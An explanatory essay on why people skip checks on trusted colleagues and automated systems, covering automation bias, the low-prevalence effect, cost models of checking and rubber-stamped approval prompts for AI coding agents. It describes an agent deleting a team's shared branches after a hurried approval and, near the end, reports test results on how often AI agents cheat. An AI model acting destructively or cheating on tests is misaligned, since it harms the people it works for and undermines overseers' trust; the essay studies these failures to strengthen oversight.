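# The social cost of verification and why overseers skip checks on trusted people and systems

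## What counts as a check, and how checks get skipped

The social cost of verification is the damage a check can do to relationships and standing. A junior doctor who recalculates a consultant's dose may give offence, and may look foolish if the dose was right. This is one of several reasons why people whose job is to check a superior, a colleague or a machine often approve the work without examining it. The habit occurs in hospitals, cockpits, audit firms and public offices, and psychologists and engineers have studied parts of it since the middle of the twentieth century. It can now also occur with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, because many of them repeatedly pause for a person's approval.

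Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, which writes code and runs commands on the developer's computer, to clean up old branches, the parallel copies of a project in which programmers keep unfinished work. Before running each command, the agent shows it to the developer and asks for permission. The early commands list files or run tests, and the developer reads them before approving. Thirty or forty requests later, the developer clicks "approve" as soon as the box appears. One of the commands approved this way deletes every branch that matches a pattern, including the copies on the team's shared server, when the developer had meant only the ones on the laptop. Colleagues lose work. The series of approvals is invented, but the deletion is modelled on a real example. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a command of this kind among examples adapted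 from an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. General carelessness doesn't explain this well. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still approved some of its actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners similar questions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they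 approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained, "Every 10 seconds I have to click something." Both studies rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own behavior, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

A check, or verification, is an act that could reveal an error before the error does harm. A signature or click that could not have revealed the error is not a check, however conscientious the person is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of the command "python3 setup.py". The command runs a script that could contain anything, so a developer who reads only the command can't tell what approving it will do. Reading the script would be a check. The analysis links 31 of the reports to uninformative prompts like this one, and 80 to users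 who had let all actions run without prompts.

An overseer is a person whose job is to check another person's or a system's work and who can stop it. Engineers and lawyers speak of a human in the loop when a system's output or action takes effect only after a person approves it, but this arrangement can be in place while nobody checks anything. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the decisions, and excludes oversight that is a "procedural formality". Such a formality is commonly called rubber-stamping, which means approving something without an examination that could have led to a refusal.

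The remaining terms come from research on automation. Complacency means monitoring a reliable system less closely than its possible failures warrant. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when a person acts on the system's wrong advice. A pharmacist makes an omission error by overlooking a dangerous combination of drugs because the software raised no alert, and a commission error by changing a correct dose because the software recommended it. Complacency and automation bias overlap a good deal, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) combines them in a single model. Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to warnings or approval requests because there are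 many of them and few matter, which is roughly what happened to the developer by the fortieth box.

### Three failures that look alike in a log

Suppose the team goes back to the log of the developer's session and finds that the developer approved the deletion, and when. (Many teams could not do this, since only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.) The approval alone is weak evidence that the developer checked the command. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but most prompts concern harmless commands, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of those too.

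Even when the approval is plainly a mistake, the log entry has at least three possible explanations. The developer may never have read the command (not looking), or may have read it without taking in the words that mattered (looking without seeing). Or the developer may have noticed that the command reached the shared server, felt uneasy, and approved it anyway (seeing without saying), perhaps because a senior colleague had written the instructions and a query would sound like criticism.

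Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found a way to tell such cases apart. They had 88 engineering students supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis and, if the student confirmed it, carried out the repair. The display hid the readings needed to verify the diagnosis. Clicking on a tank, flow meter or graph revealed its reading for ten seconds, so the computer recorded which readings each student opened. The aid diagnosed five or twenty faults correctly in a row and then got one wrong. Half the students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had consulted and what those readings had shown.

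Eleven students followed the aid's wrong advice. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened every one but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as standard, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the display had shown a much lower flow. The eleventh had looked at the readings and remembered that they contradicted the aid, but followed it anyway and could give no clear reason. Bad memory alone does not explain the four cases, because only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had gaps in their recall.

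Eleven people are too few to establish how common each failure is. The experiment was also unlikely to show seeing without saying, because the diagnosis didn't come from a person who might take offence or hold a grudge. A motive for staying silent is easier to find in an office. The EDPS observes that operators may let a system's output stand because they fear the consequences of overriding it, especially if the system later turns out to have been right. Looking without seeing may well happen with current agents too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), reviewers missed small errors that had large effects, even though they had the step-by-step record of an agent that operates a computer.

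An employer who wants proof of attention usually asks for a trace of it, such as initials on a form or an entry in a book. But Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote of control-room operators who had to keep a log that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Her short paper on industrial plants, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), became a founding text on the human side of automation. Its argument starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and to watch the automatic system in case it fails.

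Watching is the part that people do worst. Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happened. An alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and an operator whose equipment has worked well for a long time will not be looking. She thought it a more serious problem that a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job properly. The computer weighs more factors, more quickly, than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, and may lack the knowledge even for that. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she concluded. Practice would help, but automation takes it away, and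 she suspected that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, would need the largest investment in training.

Unlike Bainbridge's operator, a developer does not have to watch a dial for half an hour, because a coding agent pauses until the developer answers. The limit from the vigilance experiments therefore does not apply directly, but Bainbridge's point about knowledge does. A developer who hands over a task because the agent is better at using the tools is poorly equipped to judge its commands, and this is likely to get worse as the developer does less of the work by hand.

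### When a check pays

Skipping a check is sometimes the right decision. Somebody who verified everything would finish nothing, and most of the work would turn out to have been fine. A check pays when

p × d × L > t + s

where p is the chance that the work contains an error, d the chance that the check finds the error if it is there, L the loss the error would cause, t the cost of the time the check takes, and s its social cost. The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average. The right side is its price.

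In an invented example, one command in 1,000 is harmful, a careful reading catches 80% of the harmful ones, and each one that gets through costs $2,000. Reading a command is then worth 0.001 × 0.8 × $2,000, or $1.60. It takes 30 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour, which costs $0.50, so the developer should read it. But if the command comes from a script the team leader wrote, and the developer would pay $2 to avoid seeming to doubt it, this social cost raises the total to $2.50 and the developer skips the check. The developer would also skip it without the social cost if only one command in 10,000 were harmful, because the check would then be worth $0.16. On these figures, checking breaks even at one harmful command in 3,200 without the social cost, and at one in 640 with it.

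The formula is a simplification. It leaves out false alarms, where the checker stops something that was fine, and it treats d and t as separate, although a longer look usually finds more. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models people checking AI drafts, with a chance of finding an error that rises with the minutes spent and then levels off. The model doesn't include social cost, but like the formula, it yields an error rate below which checking is not worth the time. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to undo if it is missed, that rate is about 0.85%. The worker in the model also acts on the error rate he believes in, which may be far from the true one.

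Overseers respond to the benefit and effort of checking, at least in the laboratory, though they presumably don't do this arithmetic explicitly. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when a correct result earned them a bonus, which made checking more worthwhile. They relied more on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations were harder to understand, because checking then took more effort.

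The four main explanations of skipped checks stress different terms, and the choice between them has practical consequences. Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to the label "over-reliance" because it covers several mechanisms, and because the favoured responses, training and new procedures, don't address all of them.

On the attention view, d falls because people who watch a dependable system stop noticing its errors, even when they mean to pay attention. If the developer's chance of spotting a harmful command drops from 80% to 20%, the same 30 seconds of reading is worth $0.40, which is less than it costs. The four students who opened every reading but took in too little were in this position, and got almost no benefit from the time they spent.

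On the economic view, the overseer is thinking clearly and the stakes are low. The decision depends on the probability of an error times the resulting loss (p × L), so skipping a check is sensible when errors are rare or do little harm. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) applied this reasoning to computer security, arguing that users who ignore advice about passwords and warnings are behaving rationally because the direct losses it prevents are generally smaller than the indirect burdens it imposes.

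The social view emphasizes s, which has two parts that arise at different times. The first arises when a checker asks a colleague to show the working, which can give offence even if the working is sound. The second arises from objecting to the work, so only a checker who has found a fault faces it. A person can therefore complete the check, see the error, and keep quiet. The size of s is much less clear when a machine did the work. A developer cannot offend a program, but may offend the colleague who chose or configured it.

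The workload view attributes skipped checks to the conditions of the job, specifically how long a check takes (t) and who bears the loss (L). One 30-second check is negligible, but 200 a day take an hour and forty minutes, and few employers set that time aside. If a command needs two minutes of reading, the check costs $2 and fails the test. Lijo notes that the loss from a missed error often falls on someone other than the person who let it through. If the developer would bear only a quarter of the $2,000 loss, a careful reading is worth $0.40 to the developer but $1.60 to the firm.

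## The attention view: people stop seeing errors in systems that are usually right

Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, mostly explain skipped checks by attention. A pilot or a developer has limited attention and several things to watch. On this view, when a system has been right for a long time, people look at it less often and take in less each time, without deciding to and usually without noticing. Parasuraman and Manzey, whose 2010 review put complacency and automation bias into one model, concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. If they are right, reminding overseers to be careful will achieve little, because most already believe they are being careful.

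In the founding experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer. During four half-hour sessions, they tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its detection rate stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than the people with the changeable one. Some of the constant routines had a low detection rate, so a steady record may make people less watchful even if it isn't a good one.

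When monitoring was the only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so the failures were easy enough to see. Participants missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel. This is a different problem from the one Bainbridge described, that people can't watch a source where little happens for more than half an hour. A developer who starts an agent and turns to other work is in much the same position as these participants.

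The 1993 experiment compared one kind of automation with another, so it couldn't show whether people would have noticed more with no automation at all. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in full. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this half that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and the map never did.

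The aid failed to flag six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the unflagged events, while students without it, who had the same gauges and map, missed 0.18. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although a glance at an instrument they knew to be accurate would have exposed the mistake.

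The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. They guessed afterwards that it had announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain their reliance. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still raised the total score. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events where the aid was correct, and about 6 fewer among the 12 where it was wrong. This count may overstate the benefit because it weights all events equally, and an event the aid misses could be one that causes a crash.

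A person can follow a computer's wrong instruction because they never look at the gauge, or because they look at it and trust the computer more. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that clearly presented both sources of information. In one, 70 students imagined flying an airliner whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was described as more reliable. A similar scenario about a car produced an average of −0.01.

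Skitka took this to mean that people who obey a wrong instruction have mostly not looked at the other evidence. The scenarios are an easy test, since participants did not have to operate a joystick at the same time. They also leave out an intermediate case, the engineering students in Manzey's experiment who opened every reading but did not take in what it showed.

Parasuraman and Manzey's model allows for both. A system's record and a person's disposition make the person ready to rely on the system. This does little harm while the person has time to spare. Under the pressure of other tasks, it becomes a bias of attention, and the person looks at fewer readings or looks at them without processing them. Usually the system is right and nothing bad happens, which strengthens the habit. When the system fails, the person makes an omission error if it stayed silent or a commission error if it gave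 bad advice. If the person notices the failure, the habit weakens.

One consequence is that overseers catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves. In an invented example, a system errs once in 100 cases and its overseer catches 80% of the errors, so 2 errors in every 1,000 cases get through. The developers then improve the system until it errs once in 1,000 cases. The overseer, used to the better record, watches less closely and catches only 40% of the errors, so 0.6 in every 1,000 cases get through. The system makes one-tenth as many errors as before, but the number that get through falls only to about one-third.

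### Why people miss what is rare

People tend to miss things that rarely appear, even when they keep looking at the screen. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, has raised the share people miss from 10% to 30 or 40% in experiments.

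People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those 27% of the time. If an agent issued one harmful command in 1,000, that command would be as rare as the items in the second group, though searching code is different from searching pictures, and some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

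The leading explanation involves two thresholds. A searcher has to settle how much evidence is enough to say that a target is there, and how long to look before giving up. When targets become rare, people demand more evidence and, in most experiments, stop sooner. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object stays about the same. Demanding more evidence isn't foolish in itself. According to signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, a person who wants to keep losses down should report a target only when

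LR > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

where LR is how many times likelier the sight would be with a target present than without one, p the share of cases that contain a target, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If half the cases contain a target and both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 1, and the person should go with whichever answer the evidence favours. If one case in 1,000 contains a target, the threshold is 999. It returns to 1 only if a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm.

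Part of the low-prevalence effect is a sensible response to the odds, but it does damage in jobs where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Feedback seems to strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards, blood cells and unfamiliar faces in which people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they learned their results as they went along. After being told many times that they were right to report nothing, people come to expect nothing. An overseer who approves hundreds of items and never hears of a problem gets much the same feedback.

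*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation closer to the attention view. Sixty people searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the researchers' analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

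That is a strong conclusion to draw from people's own reports of where their minds were, especially as the researchers could not control who drifted off and when. They also gave no feedback, to keep participants from connecting their errors with their wandering thoughts. But feedback seems to be what raises people's demand for evidence, so the two explanations may both be right, under different conditions.

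Giving up early does not fully explain why people miss rare targets. In *No stone unturned* (2026), participants had to rotate virtual cubes to find a T on one of the sides. They missed more targets when targets were rare, although they spent as long on the empty displays as other people did. Caruso and colleagues also mention a simpler cause, which is that the hand tends to repeat a response it has already made many times. A developer who has clicked through dozens of approval boxes might recognise this tendency.

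Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) points out that radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and that researchers have found the effect hard to reduce.

### Code that looked fine

Most of this evidence comes from gauges and pictures, which a person can take in at a glance, whereas code has to be read. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On another two, it had a visible defect that made the automatic tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. On the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke a written requirement or failed on an unusual case. The researchers had warned all participants that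 the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The rate varied by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure is a poor guide to code in general. The easiest defect was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero.

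In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required tests. In 23 cases, this was only a generic step, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Such a step would not usually reveal the defect, and when it could not, it wasn't a check. In 35 cases, the participant produced evidence that could expose the defect. In five of those 35, the participant had the evidence on the screen but did not see what it meant, as happened with Manzey's students.

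This fits the attention view only in part. People who reran the supplied example were attending to the task, but they hadn't worked out what could go wrong with it. Knowledge mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. Bainbridge worried that operators would lack the knowledge to judge the machine, and such a lack explains these figures at least as well as a lapse of attention does.

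The attention view better explains what participants knew about their own performance. Of the 43 unfixed silent defects with confidence ratings, there were 34 (79%) where participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.12 when participants had missed the defect and 4.30 when they had fixed it, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking whether they were sure.

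Participants did have some sense of how hard they had looked. The sixteen who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other AI users. One admitted to knowingly skipping evaluation and said, "I do not think it is an awareness problem." Another said that when very busy, "I might not even realize" it was happening. The claim that people withdraw attention without any idea that they are doing so is probably too strong. Participants in the experiment instead misjudged whether their effort had been enough.

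Parasuraman and Manzey's loop predicts that people will check better just after a failure they have noticed, and that this improvement will fade as the system succeeds. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This drop matches the 1993 finding that people stayed alert when a routine had an uneven record.

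But the first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six, who also faced a different mix of tasks. Across all the silent defects, participants did no better after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%). Another result suggests that a lesson can last longer than one task. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of that rise, and so could suspicion. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions", which people are less likely to suspect at work.

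### Doctors, and the missing comparison

If expertise gave much protection against missing errors, trained physicians should show it. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in NEJM AI, with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases.

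In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, three physicians scored the participating physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Participants given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some wrong advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group given some wrong advice. Since the planted errors affected only half the cases, they may have lowered scores on those cases by about twice as much as the averages suggest. Participants did not have to open the recommendations.

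Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected to calling this automation bias. They argued that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source, so the trial does not isolate a bias toward machines. Their objection is reasonable, because both groups got their advice from the same machine, and the same errors in a colleague's referral letter might have misled the physicians just as badly. The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so some of the 14-point difference could have come from good advice helping one group rather than errors harming the other.

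A trial that settled the matter would give physicians the same recommendations, in the same words, under two names. Half would believe that the advice came from an AI, and half that it came from a human colleague with the same stated record. Within each half, some would get correct advice and some the planted errors. The bias toward machines is then

(A₁ − A₀) − (H₁ − H₀)

where A₁ and A₀ are the average scores with correct and with wrong advice from the AI, and H₁ and H₀ the same scores with advice from the colleague. If wrong advice costs 14 points under either name, the result is zero, and the physicians have a weakness for plausible mistakes in general. If it costs 14 points from the AI and 6 from the colleague, 8 points are peculiar to the machine. A fifth group with no advice would show how much of each gap is harm. The trial would need many more than 44 physicians, because a difference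 between two differences is hard to measure precisely.

The same objection applies to a larger study of physicians. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) presented 105 physicians with 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless, because under either one 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

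The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer for both was 50. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, when the right answer was zero. In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also measured the physicians' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this one was. Neither affected how often the physicians gave the drug.

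This is hard to call a simple lapse of attention, since each result appeared on the screen and the physicians had no other task. The labels shaped the evidence they saw. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. Those totals would seem to confirm the label. To find the error, physicians had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but on average they left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Real doctors can also use a patient's history, which the experiment left out, and the participants might have been warier if the instructions had said that the AI was experimental.

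Vinas and colleagues had run nearly the same experiments in 2025 with anonymous internet users, without presenting the labels as the work of an AI, and found the same pattern. This gives some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but the two studies differ in their participants as well as their labels, so comparing them can't replace a proper control group. Students in Skitka's scenarios showed no overall preference for the computer when they could see both sources equally well, which also gives some support.

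Part of the objection doesn't apply to the 1999 experiment. The aid gave no wrong information on the six silent events, at least in the ordinary sense, and the experiment included a group with no aid. The rise in missed events from 0.18 to 2.44 is therefore good evidence that having a dependable aid made students watch the instruments less. A human copilot who called out 94 events in 100 might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

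## The economic view: skipping a check is often the reasonable choice

Even an overseer who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some errors, so a missed error does not show that the overseer was careless. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to the research on complacency in 2000. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that calling operators complacent blames them for missing a signal, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design." By their argument, a researcher who wants to show complacency must first work out how often a person should look, and then show that the person looked less often.

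The best rate balances the price of looking against the price of finding out late. Suppose that faults arise at random, λ per minute on average, that an unnoticed fault costs h per minute, and that each look costs c in attention taken from other work. An operator who looks every τ minutes will find a fault, on average, half an interval after it began. The cost per minute is then roughly

c / τ + λ × h × τ / 2

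which is lowest when

τ = √(2c / (λ × h))

If a fault occurs once in 100 minutes and costs $10 for each minute it goes unnoticed, and each look costs five cents, the operator should look once a minute. If faults are 100 times rarer, once in ten minutes is enough. An operator who cuts back that far may seem complacent to a supervisor, but is keeping the expected total cost as low as possible. Someone who looks once a minute will miss about two-thirds of the warnings that stay on the display for only 20 seconds. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the operator's other work would suffer if they looked more often.

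Counting missed faults is therefore not enough to show complacency. Researchers also need to fix the fault rate, the penalty for a miss and the value of the other tasks, let participants learn them, and record where people look. The 1993 flight-simulation experiment showed that people with a constant routine missed more malfunctions, but not that they looked less often than they should have. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. They then applied the result to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, but their efficiency improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have reduced it.

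The same model does not fit the economic view well, because the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People may not adjust much to reliability anyway. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays, and they caught failures at about the same rate on each. Under both the economic view and the attention view, we would expect people to neglect the most reliable display somewhat.

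### How often an agent should ask

A designer can use the same kind of calculation to decide when an agent should stop for confirmation. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) began *When Should Users Check?* by watching eight people use agents for jobs such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one also said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself." When a result looked wrong, people usually read the record from the beginning to the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

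A late check therefore risks a long search and a lot of repeated work, while frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong. If the user last verified step i and will next look after step j, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = c + P × B(j) + Σ Qₘ × (Rₘ + B(m − 1))

where c is the time the check takes, P the chance that every step since i is right, and B(j) the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The sum covers each step m at which the first mistake could have happened. Qₘ is the chance that it happened there, and Rₘ the time needed to find it, correct it and redo the work. A program starts at the last step and works backwards, finding the best next checkpoint from each position. In a five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85 or 90%. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule has checks after the second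 and third, and then lets the last two run together.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person supervised each kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent erred early and about 2% when it erred in the middle of the task, but added 4.5% when it erred late.

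These results apply more to error-prone agents than to reliable ones. Six of each person's seven runs contained an error, and the model assumed that a step succeeded between 87.5% and 93% of the time. With one error in 1,000 steps, the same calculation would put the checks much further apart. It also assumes that a user who looks at a wrong result will recognise it, although people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study. Finally, it counts only time, which leaves out irreversible harm such as deleting the only copy of a file. Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

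People already make a rough version of this calculation. The AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked more when the stakes were high and less once a system had done well. In the programming experiment that followed, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. At $60 an hour, the extra five minutes cost $5, though some of that time presumably went on the repair. Spending that $5 is well worth it for a program that bills customers, but not for a script that somebody will run once and delete.

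### Believing by default

People often don't consider whether to check. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, they believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, such as a motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. This habit works because most messages are true. If 99 in 100 are true, someone who believes them all is right 99% of the time, while a sceptic who catches 60% of the false messages but wrongly doubts 20% of the true ones is right just under 80% of the time.

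*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to AI and fact-checking, starting with students who used references that an AI had made up. Levine regards fact-checking as the best way to find out whether a claim is accurate, but people don't think to do it unless they have a reason to be suspicious. A made-up reference doesn't give them one, because it has authors, a year and a plausible title. One of Dissanayake's interviewees became careful only after discovering that an article cited by an AI did not exist, and said this "snapped me out of it."

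This only partly supports the economic view. Believing by default may be a good policy on average, but a person who follows it isn't weighing the stakes of each message. If acting on a false message costs $2,000 and a needless doubt costs 50 cents, the believer loses $2,000 per 100 messages and the sceptic about $810, even though the sceptic is wrong far more often.

### What a clean record proves

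The case for dropping human approval of routine commands, which some developers of agents now make, depends on errors being rare and on somebody knowing that they are. What the overseer usually has is a run of work that turned out fine. If each output has the same chance p of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance of n clean outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

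p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean outputs, the upper bound is still about 1%. For the developer in the earlier example, reading a command broke even when one command in 3,200 was harmful, or about 0.03%. The upper bound would fall to that level after about 9,600 clean commands.

A decision about costs should use the best estimate of p, not a cautious upper bound. Someone who initially thought every error rate equally likely would estimate p as 1 / (n + 2), or 0.33% after 300 clean commands. This is still ten times the break-even rate, so the developer should keep reading. If a harmful command could do only $20 of damage, however, the break-even rate would be about 3%, and 30 clean commands would be enough to justify stopping.

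Both estimates assume that the overseer would have noticed an error. If checks catch only 40% of errors, the upper bound after 300 checks that find nothing is 2.5%. A person who approves without reading learns about p only when something breaks.

A short record can still persuade people. Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, describes a near miss on the railway at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their site without incident while trains were running, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch. They later agreed that complacency had played a part. By the formula, one uneventful walk leaves an upper bound of 95%. The workers already knew a good deal about railways, but that morning's walk should have added almost nothing to what they knew.

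A long record can also mislead if errors cluster in unusual cases. Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are unusual, a fifth of those are harmful, and all other commands are safe. A run of 300 commands will contain about three unusual ones, and there is a 51% chance that all three are fine. The overseer would then have seen 300 clean commands, but only three would be evidence about the unusual kind, so the upper bound on the harm rate for unusual commands would be 63%. The developer who approved the fatal deletion had probably seen many file listings and test runs go well, but few deletions.

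A track record also applies only to the system that produced it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, presents tests of how often AI agents cheat. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These tests don't measure cheating in ordinary work, but the gaps are so wide that experience with one model is a poor guide to another, even from the same company. A developer whose tool switches models should disregard much of the old record.

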